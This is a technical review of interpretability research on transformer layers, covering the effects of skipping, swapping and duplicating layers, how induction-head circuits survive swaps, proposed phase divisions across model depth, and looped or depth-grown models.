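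Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematics and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than common-sense tasks do. The evidence for this is incomplete, because skipping layers also reduced performance most on GSM8K and ARC, even though skipping keeps the remaining layers in order. These two benchmarks may be sensitive to any disturbance. Showing a special dependence on order would require comparing the tasks at settings where skipping harms them equally, and checking whether reordering harms the reasoning tasks more.

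The tolerance also varies between models. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, while Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering. In both Llama and Pythia, the altered block was centred on the midpoint, where the model is supposed to shift from feature engineering to prediction ensembling. The gradual decline in Llama suggests that the two kinds of work overlap or can partly run out of order. If every feature had to be complete before prediction began, shuffling a wide block around the midpoint should have made performance collapse.

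Not every transformer tolerates reordering so well. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) tested models that make predictions from tables of data instead of text. Across 60 datasets, shuffling the layers lowered mean accuracy from 0.806 to 0.650, and reversing their order lowered it to 0.682. A complete reversal also moves the first and last layers, which Sun and colleagues kept in place, so moving them may account for much of these drops. Shuffling did slightly more harm than reversal, even though reversal changes the relative order of every pair of layers, so the number of reversed pairs cannot be all that matters.

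A model can learn to use different layer orders if its training varies them. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses the order of its layers as it runs. The model used different orders for different strategies for solving sudoku and maze problems, and the researchers could impose a strategy by changing the order. This provides little evidence about ordinary models, whose layers always ran in the same order during training.

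### Overwriting one layer with a copy of another

Repeating the centre layer in Llama did more harm than skipping the block, although it kept the model at its full depth. A similar calculation explains how this can happen. If a copy of the later layer overwrites the earlier one, the stream loses $f$ and receives $g$ twice, so the main part of the error is $f - g$. When $f$ and $g$ have equal length and are at right angles, that error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as $f$, so replacing the layer is worse than deleting it. (The worked example hides this, because both functions equal 0.1 at $x = 1$.)

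Repeated copies make the problem worse because they all push in the same direction. Suppose five layers each add a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and copies of the fifth replace the other four. The four lost vectors have a combined length of 2, and the four extra copies have a combined length of 4. The total error is $\sqrt{4 + 16} \approx 4.5$, compared with 2 if the four layers were skipped. Real layers would respond to the altered stream, so these numbers are only illustrative. They fit Sun and colleagues' observation that the repeated layer pushes the stream away from the range of vectors that middle layers normally share.

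Garcia compares replacement and interchange systematically, measuring each by the KL divergence between the altered and original models. Replacement can go in either direction, so the score takes the worse of the two:

$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j) = \max\big(\mathrm{KL}_{\,i \leftarrow j},\ \mathrm{KL}_{\,j \leftarrow i}\big)$$

Here $i \leftarrow j$ means that a copy of layer $j$ overwrites layer $i$. Replacement is scored in both directions and the preprint takes the maximum, while interchange needs only one measurement. The preprint calls taking the maximum conservative, but it makes replacement look worse relative to interchange. Among neighbouring layers of Qwen3-8B, the mean replacement score is 1.13 with the maximum and 0.75 with the average of the two directions.

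Garcia tested all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 medium by replacing one layer with the other and measuring the KL divergence, using 100 prompts of 128 tokens. The divergence was below 0.10 for 98 pairs, including 18 below 0.05. Nine of the ten most similar pairs were in layers 4 to 8. The closest pair was layers 4 and 5 on a mixed set of prompts that included code, dialogue and poetry, but layers 1 and 2 on Wikipedia text. The measured similarity of two layers therefore depends partly on the text.

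### Interchange is gentler mainly between neighbours

Garcia states in the preprint's main text that interchange did not do more damage than replacement in any model or pair, but results from Garcia's own smaller models contradict this. To test whether position encoding matters, Garcia trained two matched 16-layer models, one with learned position vectors like GPT-2's and one with rotary encoding, which Pythia uses. The table gives the median ratio of interchange damage to replacement damage. The bottom row gives the number of pairs of layers that change order when two layers trade places.

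| Distance between the two layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| Rotary encoding | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Pairs whose order changes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Swapping adjacent layers clearly does less damage than replacement, but by the time the layers are three apart, swapping does more damage in both models. This is probably because each swapped layer also moves to the other side of every layer between them. Position encoding makes much less difference than distance.

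The gap between replacement damage and interchange damage widens during training. Garcia tracked pairs of neighbouring layers in two 24-layer Pythia models and subtracted interchange damage from replacement damage. The mean difference rose unsteadily, from 0.035 to 0.263 in Pythia 410M and from 0.034 to 0.403 in Pythia 1.4B. A few pairs account for much of the increase in Pythia 1.4B, where the median difference was only 0.067 at the end of training.

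This difference can grow during training simply because both kinds of damage grow, so an increase does not by itself show that layers become harder to copy than to reorder. Layers contribute little that is useful before training, so replacing or interchanging them does little damage at first. If replacement damage then grew from 0.05 to 0.5 and interchange damage from 0.02 to 0.2, the difference would grow tenfold, but the ratio of interchange to replacement damage would stay at 0.4. The ratio at each checkpoint would be more informative.

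Garcia also used the two scores to choose layers for deletion, and this worked very differently in two models of similar size.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 32 |
| Lowest replacement KL | 0.171 | 0.005 |
| Lowest interchange KL | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| Perplexity rise after deleting three layers, chosen by interchange | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| The same, chosen by replacement | 48.1% | 39.1% |
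| The same, chosen at random | 17.2% | 40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, choosing layers by interchange looks nearly five times safer than choosing them by replacement, in large part because the replacement score performed so badly, selecting layers 28, 31 and 32. The 10.2% rise for interchange comes from a version of the method that picks layers only from a block in the middle. When the method spread its choices out, the rise was 15.3%, barely better than the random choice.

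In Llama 3.1 8B, interchange did less damage than replacement for all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, but the two scores were equally useful for choosing which layers to delete. Neither score was meaningfully better than random choice for deleting three layers, though both were when Garcia deleted five. A low interchange score means only that a layer can swap places with its neighbour with little damage. For example, if two layers each add a fixed vector, swapping them changes nothing, but deleting either one could still ruin the prediction.

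### How circuits survive a swap

An induction head needs information that an earlier head has written, so a model should lose some of its ability to copy patterns if those two heads run in the wrong order. But swapping two adjacent layers reverses the heads' order only if they are in those two layers. If the heads are two or more layers apart, the earlier one still runs first.

Swapping neighbouring layers reverses few links in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. The circuit has 48 possible links if every duplicate-token head can feed every S-inhibition head, and likewise for previous-token to induction heads, induction to S-inhibition heads, and S-inhibition heads to name movers. Only three of the 11 possible swaps of neighbouring layers reverse any of these links.

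| Layers swapped | Links reversed | Links of the same kind that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Previous-token head 4.11 to induction heads 5.5, 5.8 and 5.9 | 5 of 8 |
| 6 and 7 | Induction head 6.9 to S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 | 14 of 16 |
| 8 and 9 | S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 | 8 of 12 |

After layers 4 and 5 are swapped, the induction heads originally in layer 5 run before head 4.11 and can no longer use its output. They can still use the output of head 2.2, the previous-token head in layer 2, and the induction head in layer 6 can use both outputs. The links between heads are not equally strong, so the number of broken links does not directly determine how much performance is lost. Ferrando and colleagues also report redundancy in the connections between early previous-token heads and later induction heads, which would reduce the effect of losing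 a few.

Running layers 2 to 10 in reverse order would reverse 40 of the 48 links, all except those from the duplicate-token heads in layer 0. If the circuit correctly describes how GPT-2 small does the task, the model should then fail at it, even if its predictions on ordinary text got worse only gradually.

Very shallow models have no backup for the heads that induction depends on. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a model with two layers, one head in each, and no MLPs, so only the first-layer head can give the induction head the previous-token information it needs. Likewise, Adam Scherlis's replication in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that the induction head's matching relied mainly on the previous-token head one layer below. Swapping the layers in such a model should destroy induction.

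Swapping two neighbouring layers reverses the order of one pair of layers, which is a smaller share of the possible connections in a deeper model. A 12-layer model has 66 pairs of layers, and a 48-layer model has 1,128. Deep models could therefore look more tolerant of swaps even if each connection mattered as much as it does in a shallow model.

### Averages can hide a broken circuit

Like a deletion, a swap could break a circuit without changing the average result much. For example, if the KL divergence is 2 on one token in fifty and zero on the rest, the average is 0.04, which is below Garcia's 0.05 threshold for strong similarity.

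Garcia found that swapping layers 4 and 6 of GPT-2 medium produced a mean KL divergence of 0.042, but the divergence reached 1.00 on the worst prompt. Garcia attributes such extremes to prompts with unusual token distributions and does not examine whether those prompts require copying.

Benchmarks can reveal losses that perplexity understates. When Garcia deleted the layer of Qwen3-8B with the best interchange score, perplexity rose by only 2.5%, but accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 66.2% to 49.6%. HellaSwag accuracy fell much less, from 74.6% to 71.4%. Garcia deleted a layer rather than swapping layers, but Lad and colleagues' averages over a million tokens could hide the same kind of loss.

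No known study swaps a language model's layers and then measures induction directly. Such a study could test induction with the usual repeated random sequences. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) used these sequences to compare ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with models that have a separate component for copying. The models with the extra component copied better, although they had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. A swap experiment should therefore measure copying as well as count induction heads.

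GPT-2 small would be a good first model for testing whether layer swaps harm copying by breaking the links from previous-token heads to induction heads. By the broadest count, its previous-token heads are in layers 2 to 6 and its induction heads are in layers 5 to 11. Only three swaps of adjacent layers can put an induction head before a previous-token head that normally precedes it: 4 and 5, 5 and 6, or 6 and 7. If those links matter, these swaps should harm copying more than swapping layers 8 and 9 does, after adjusting for the damage each swap does on ordinary text. Running the same pairs in parallel and summing their outputs would also cut the links, but the earlier layer would still receive its normal input. This would help separate the effect of losing the links from the effects of unfamiliar input.

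The same experiment on GPT-2 XL would also help show where heads sit in deeper models. If heads stay at the same relative depth, layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small correspond to about layers 17 and 21 of GPT-2 XL, and swapping two adjacent layers could not reverse the order of the linked heads. If both head types instead stay at the same layer numbers, the link still runs from layer 4 to layer 5, and swapping those two layers should reduce the model's ability to copy.

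## Do deeper models stretch every stage or only some of them?

Deleting or swapping layers in one model cannot show what a deeper model does with its extra layers. The two studies that compare models of different depths most directly disagree about this, but less than their conclusions suggest. Csordás and colleagues conclude that a deeper model spreads the same computation over all its layers, as proportional placement predicts, while Lombardo and colleagues conclude that most of the extra layers go to the middle. For the pair of models that Csordás and colleagues compared, the two accounts differ by only a few layers. Growth is also fairly close to proportional in one of Lombardo and colleagues' two model families.

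### Predicting a deep model from a shallow one

If a deeper model uses its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the outputs of those layers should be hard to predict from a shallow model's residual stream. If it does the same work in smaller steps, each of its layers should resemble some layer of the shallow model.

To test this, Csordás and colleagues used Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. The models share a tokenizer, so their token positions line up. For every pair of layers, the researchers trained a linear map $f_{\ell m}$ that predicts the large model's stream at layer $\ell$ from the small model's stream at layer $m$. That makes 1,344 maps, each with a relative error of

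$$\frac{\lVert h_\ell^{14B} - f_{\ell m}(h_m^{1.5B}) \rVert}{\lVert h_\ell^{14B} \rVert}$$

The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a map that always outputs zero. On a heatmap, the errors are lowest along the diagonal, where the two layers have the same relative depth. For instance, layer 14 of the small model should best match layer 24 of the large one.

Csordás and colleagues call the diagonal clear and note that some ranges of layers are easier to predict than others. Their main text doesn't quantify how fast the error rises away from the diagonal. That number matters because the two ends of the diagonal are almost guaranteed. Both models start from the same tokens and finish by predicting the next token of the same text, so their first layers should match, and so should their last. Between those ends, any two models whose residual streams change gradually will show some path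 from one corner of the heatmap to the other. The informative finding is that this path looks roughly straight, though a small bend would be hard to see in a heatmap.

The error measure may also hide differences. Stream vectors tend to point in similar directions whatever the text, so a map can have a low error by predicting what they have in common. If a constant vector made up 90% of the squared length, a map that predicted only that vector would have an error of about 0.32 without using the text at all. Subtracting the average vector before measuring the error would prevent this.

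Csordás and colleagues provide better evidence for proportional placement. They found that skipping a layer in the Llama 3.1 models stops having much effect on later tokens about halfway up. The three models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, a much wider range than the Qwen pair. If this change always happened at layer 16, its relative depth in the largest model would be 0.13. If it always happened 16 layers from the output, its relative depth would be 0.88. Both are too far from the middle to match the finding, even if "halfway" is only approximate.

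### Tracking where the prediction sits in the stream

Lombardo and colleagues studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their corrected logit lens replaces the stream at each layer with

$$\tilde h_\ell = (I + A_\ell)\,h_\ell + b_\ell$$

They trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on 226 million tokens.

The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects some directions in the stream more strongly than others. A standard decomposition (the singular value decomposition) ranks these directions by strength, and the researchers call the space spanned by the strongest $k$ of them the readout subspace. Readout-subspace similarity (RSS) compares this space in neighbouring layers:

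$$\mathrm{RSS}_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r$$

The $\theta_r$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The score is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise 60° apart score (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. For their main results, Lombardo and colleagues set $k$ to 5%, 10% and 15% of the stream's width.

In all eight models, similarity rises over the first layers, stays high through the middle and falls towards the end. The researchers interpret this as three phases, in which the early layers introduce candidate next tokens, the middle layers favour one of them, and the last layers convert it into a form the output map can use. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, since they did not intervene on the models.

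The fall in similarity near the end may be partly an artefact. By then the stream is almost in the form the output map needs, so $A_\ell$ has little left to correct. RSS doesn't depend on the size of the correction, and when $A_\ell$ is close to zero, its strongest directions may be mostly training noise that differs from layer to layer. But other measurements suggest a real change. In the last phase, the layers' additions to the stream grow as much as tenfold, and the ordinary logit lens ranks the model's eventual token first 30–50% of the time, up from 3–10% in the middle phase.

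### A method that always finds three phases

To find the boundaries, Lombardo and colleagues smoothed the similarity curve and split it at the model's midpoint. In each half, they drew a straight line between the curve's two ends and chose the layer where the curve was farthest from that line. If $m$ is the middle layer and $D$ is the distance from the line, the boundaries are

$$b_1 = \underset{1 \le \ell \le m}{\arg\max}\; D_{1,m}(\ell), \qquad b_2 = \underset{m \le \ell \le L-1}{\arg\max}\; D_{m,L-1}(\ell)$$

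They repeated this for the three values of $k$ and took the most common answer, or the median if all three differed.

This procedure finds one boundary in each half of almost any curve. If similarity followed the parabola $4x(1-x)$, where $x$ is relative depth, the procedure would put boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75, splitting the depth into 25%, 50% and 25%, even though the curve has no phases. The measured averages are 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2%, which is what a slightly flatter arch would give.

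The researchers checked the shape by fitting single-peaked curves, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for most models and 0.75 at the lowest. The good fit supports a single rise and fall, but it isn't evidence of separate phases because the fitted curves are smooth. The corrected lens also becomes steadily more accurate through all three phases, with no jump at either boundary. The number of directions the stream uses peaks near the first boundary, which gives that boundary some independent support.

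The method also cannot place a boundary at the midpoint, because the midpoint is an end of both lines and its distance from them is therefore zero. So the three-phase result neither supports nor contradicts the change that Lad et al. and Csordás et al. report there.

### Which phases grow

How the phases grow is more informative than the fact that they exist. If a smooth arch stretched as models got deeper, each phase would keep its share of the layers, so a phase that took up 20% of the stack would gain 0.2 layers for each layer added. Lombardo and colleagues fitted a straight line to each phase's width within each model family, and the slopes can be compared with these shares. The table applies them to the 36 extra layers between the 28-layer and 64-layer Qwen2.5 models.

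| Phase | Average share | Expected gain if proportional | Qwen2.5 gain (slope) | OLMo2 gain (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19.8% | 7 layers | 4 (0.11) | 9 (0.26) |
| Middle | 59.0% | 21 layers | 32 (0.89) | 22 (0.62) |
| Last | 21.2% | 8 layers | 0 (0.00) | 4 (0.11) |

In Qwen2.5, the middle takes almost all the extra layers, and the last phase always starts the same number of layers from the output, which is fixed-offset placement. In OLMo2, the middle gains about as many layers as proportional placement predicts, the first phase gains slightly more than predicted, and only the last phase gains fewer. Lombardo and colleagues' summary, that the first and last phases stay roughly constant while the middle expands, describes Qwen2.5 much better than OLMo2.

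The comparison is approximate because the shares are averages over both families, whose individual shares may differ. Changing $k$ also moves a boundary by one to three layers. In Qwen2.5, the first phase gains three layers fewer than expected, which is within that range, so it is unclear whether the phase grows more slowly than the model. The last phase gains eight fewer, which is harder to explain by these approximations. Lombardo and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 1.00 for the middle phase in Qwen2.5, but each line is fitted to only about four models, so even a perfect fit is weak evidence about models of other depths.

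### Do the two results conflict?

Both studies include Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B, so the phase slopes yield a prediction for the linear maps. The 14B model has 20 more layers than the 1.5B model. Based on the Qwen slopes, about 2 of these should go to the first phase, 18 to the middle and none to the last.

If the 28-layer model has the average shares, its first phase ends after about 5.5 layers and its last begins after about 22. In the 48-layer model, these boundaries fall after about 8 and 42 layers according to the slopes, or about 9.5 and 38 if placed proportionally. The phase account predicts a diagonal that bends by about two layers at the first boundary and four at the second. Neighbouring layers have similar streams, so the band of low error is probably several layers wide, and a four-layer bend could easily go unnoticed.

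This question could be settled with the existing maps, without further training. For each layer of the large model, one would find the layer of the small model that predicts it best. Under proportional placement, the best match should move up by about 0.58 of a layer for each layer of the large model, throughout its depth. Under the phase account, it should move up by about 0.7 of a layer at the start, 0.5 in the middle and a full layer over the last six layers. Comparing the 1.5B and 32B models would be a more sensitive test, because the two predictions for the second boundary would be about eight layers apart.

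### Other ways to divide the stack

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) propose a different set of stages in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*. Conceptualization layers turn the text into an abstract representation, reasoning layers work out the answer, and textualization layers put the answer back into words. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B the same reasoning problems in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, and compared the streams at the last token.

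The similarity between a model's representations of the same question in two languages rises through the early layers, stays high through the middle and falls near the end. The similarity between different questions in one language follows roughly the opposite pattern. This is good evidence that the middle layers represent the question in a form that depends less on its language. It is much less clear where the stages begin and end.

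The first boundary is the first layer at which the same-question curve changes the direction in which it bends. With $g^k$ for the similarity at layer $k$, that is the first change of sign in

$$\Delta^2 g^k = g^{k+1} - 2g^k + g^{k-1}$$

In Llama, the rule nearly always ends the stage at layer 2, the earliest layer it can return. Random noise would also give layer 2 about 73% of the time, because these differences change sign easily. In Shao and colleagues' worked example, similarity rises unevenly from 0.745 at layer 2 to a peak of 0.851 at layer 12. Ending the stage at the peak would move the boundary from a relative depth of 0.06 to 0.39.

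The last boundary, where textualization begins, depends on the similarity between neighbouring layers. Shao and colleagues call reasoning layers idle when this similarity exceeds 0.94, and they start textualization where it drops back below 0.94, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama. But in the worked example, the same-question similarity starts its final fall after layer 23, so the streams for different languages begin to separate well before layer 30. Qwen2 had idle layers on only one of the four datasets. Shao and colleagues give no rule for placing the last boundary on the other three, yet they put it at layer 26 on all four.

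Shao and colleagues also stored the weights of one stage at a time at low precision to see which stage mattered most. On a test of ordering objects from clues, Llama scored 43.2% with the active reasoning layers at low precision and 47–49% with any other stage at low precision. The active stage contains 20 layers and the first and last stages contain two each, so the lower score may only reflect the number of layers affected.

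Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, looks at how the tokens of a whole prompt are spread out in the stream. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a stream of width $D$, let $\tilde H$ hold the tokens' vectors with their average subtracted. The token covariance map is

$$C = \frac{1}{D}\tilde H \tilde H^\top$$

which has one entry for each pair of tokens. If $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th eigenvalue in the total, the map's effective rank is

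$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Effective rank equals $n$ when the variation is spread evenly over $n$ directions and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. Eliasof calls the layer with the lowest effective rank the bottleneck.

In 14 models tested on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, effective rank fell to a minimum between the first and last layers and then rose again. In Pythia 410M, the profile was nearly flat before training, so the dip is learned. Eliasof calls this minimum a mid-layer bottleneck, but in Qwen2.5 7B it is near a relative depth of 0.11, or about layer 3 of 28. The main analysis samples only five depths per model, and the 0.11 figure comes from a finer grid of nine, where it is the first point after layer 0.

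One token with an unusually long vector could dominate the covariance and lower the effective rank. When Eliasof scaled every token's centred vector to the same length, the share of cases where effective rank was lowest between the first and last layers fell from nearly 100% to 91%, so vector length affects the result but doesn't explain most of it. The evidence for the exact layer of the minimum is weaker. Eliasof removed the weaker directions at layers around the bottleneck, and the damage to the later comparison between answers peaked within one layer of the bottleneck in only one of 12 settings.

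The table puts the proposed divisions on a common scale, along with the boundaries that *Programs-of-Layers* found by repeating and skipping blocks in a 36-layer model.

| Division | Model | Early change | Middle change | Late change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages (Lad and colleagues) | 12–48 layers | no figure | about 0.5 | about 0.9 |
| Two halves (Csordás and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | – | about 0.5 | – |
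| Three phases (Lombardo and colleagues) | average of eight | 0.20 | excluded by method | 0.79 |
| Conceptualization, reasoning, textualization (Shao and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | – | idle from 0.65–0.71, textualization from 0.97 |
| The same | Qwen2 7B | 0.11 | – | textualization from 0.96 |
| Token covariance (Eliasof) | Qwen2.5 7B | bottleneck 0.11 | – | answer accuracy peaks at 0.74 |
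| Repeating and skipping blocks (*Programs-of-Layers*) | 36 layers | 0.17 | – | 0.71 |

The change near the middle has the best support, because Lad et al. and Csordás et al. both found it, in different models and with largely different methods. However, Shao et al.'s scheme has no boundary there. In Llama 3 8B, its active reasoning stage runs from layer 2 to layer 19 or 21, so the midpoint falls well inside it.

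The early changes fall between 0.06 and 0.20 of the model's depth, or roughly layers 2 to 6 of a 32-layer model, but they may not mark the same event. Effective rank rises to a peak near the first boundary in Lombardo and colleagues' models, which include several from the Qwen2.5 family, but falls to its minimum in the early layers of the Qwen2.5 7B model that Eliasof studied. Lombardo and colleagues measured the spread of streams across a large body of text, while Eliasof measured the spread of tokens within a single prompt. Streams from different texts could move apart while the tokens within each text draw together.

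The positions of the late changes depend most on the measure used. Several fall between 0.65 and 0.79, but they are defined in different ways, including by a peak in accuracy and by a threshold on the similarity of neighbouring layers. With this many landmarks, some will also be close together by chance. Only Lombardo and colleagues measured how their boundaries move as models get deeper. Shao and colleagues' textualization stage is two layers long in both models, which is consistent with fixed-offset placement, but models of 28 and 32 layers are too similar in depth to test that.

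### Models that grow by copying layers

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) holds the final depth fixed and changes how a model acquires it. The paper compares three models that each run 36 layers for every token, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

The first was an ordinary model with 36 layers from the start. The second began with four layers and grew to 36. Eight times during training, the researchers duplicated its four middle layers, and the originals and copies then trained separately. The third was a looped model with 28 distinct layers. It ran the first ten layers once, the next eight twice and the last ten once.

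Kapl and colleagues scored attention heads on repeated random tokens and traced the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model back through training. All twelve descend from four heads in the original four-layer model. Two of those four, both in layer 2, were already strong induction heads before the first duplication, and ten of the twelve descend from them.

The copying procedure determines where their descendants can be. The original layers are numbered 0 to 3, and the first duplication gives

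$$0,1,2,3,0,1,2,3$$

The central four layers of this stack descend from 2, 3, 0 and 1. Copying them gives

$$0,1,2,3,0,1,2,3,0,1,2,3$$

and every later duplication also extends the same repeating pattern. In the final model, the layers descended from layer 2 are therefore layers 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 34, at relative depths from 0.06 to 0.97. As expected, strong induction heads recur in layers separated by multiples of four, at the same head number within each layer. The ordinary model has no comparable pattern.

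In the grown model, induction heads spread through the stack as copies of the same few heads, which fits neither placement hypothesis. An induction head in layer 2 of a four-layer model has a relative depth of 0.67. Proportional placement would move it to about layer 23 of a 36-layer model, and fixed-offset placement would keep it in layer 2 or put it in layer 34. The ordinary model reached the same depth on the same data without this pattern, so the training method can evidently influence where heads sit.

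Each copy trained independently after duplication, so the copied heads could have lost their role. Most of the strongest ones kept it, but they started with weights already suited to it, so this does not show that a model trained from scratch would benefit from induction heads at those depths. In the looped model, strong heads also recur eight layers apart, but some repetition is almost inevitable there because the same weights run twice. A head can still behave differently on the second pass because its input has changed.

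The extra induction heads contribute to few-shot performance. Kapl and colleagues ablated the strongest induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt had. When they ablated a large enough share of the heads, few-shot performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks in all three models. They also recur at the copied block's spacing, and six of the twelve strongest in the grown model come from two original heads.

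These results come from one training run per method at this size, so the exact layers could change with another seed. The four-layer spacing is less likely to change, because it follows from the copying procedure.

### Looping the middle or the whole stack

If a deeper model mainly needs a longer middle, running the middle layers several times should provide much of the benefit of extra depth. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) compares this with repeating the whole stack, using models trained from scratch with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and 4 to 16 distinct layers. In the middle-loop version, roughly the first and last thirds of the layers run once and the rest repeat as a block.

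Looping only the middle layers gave the larger improvement when training computation was limited, while looping the whole stack gave the best predictions for a fixed number of parameters when computation was not a constraint. In a 12-layer model with four loops, the middle version runs 8 layers once and 4 layers four times, for a total of 24 layers per token, while the full version runs 48. Some of the full version's advantage at an equal number of loops therefore comes from using twice as much computation.

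The advantage per unit of computation fits the idea that extra depth is most useful in the middle. The evidence is indirect, because the models learned to work with repeated layers from the start of training. A model that feeds its last layer's output back into its first could spread its stages over several passes. Locating the stages would require measuring the streams on each pass, as Lombardo and colleagues did for ordinary models.

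Looping the same layers generally helped up to about 16 repetitions, with diminishing returns, but performance eventually got worse in the small models that Ekbote and colleagues tested with up to 32. Giving each pass its own small adjustment to the shared weights helped little with two loops and more clearly with four or eight, so later passes seem to benefit from doing slightly different work. In models with 300 million parameters, these adjustments added 1.1–4.3% to the parameters outside the embedding. Doubling the number of distinct layers added 51.4% and, with similar training compute, gave better predictions than any of the adjusted loops.
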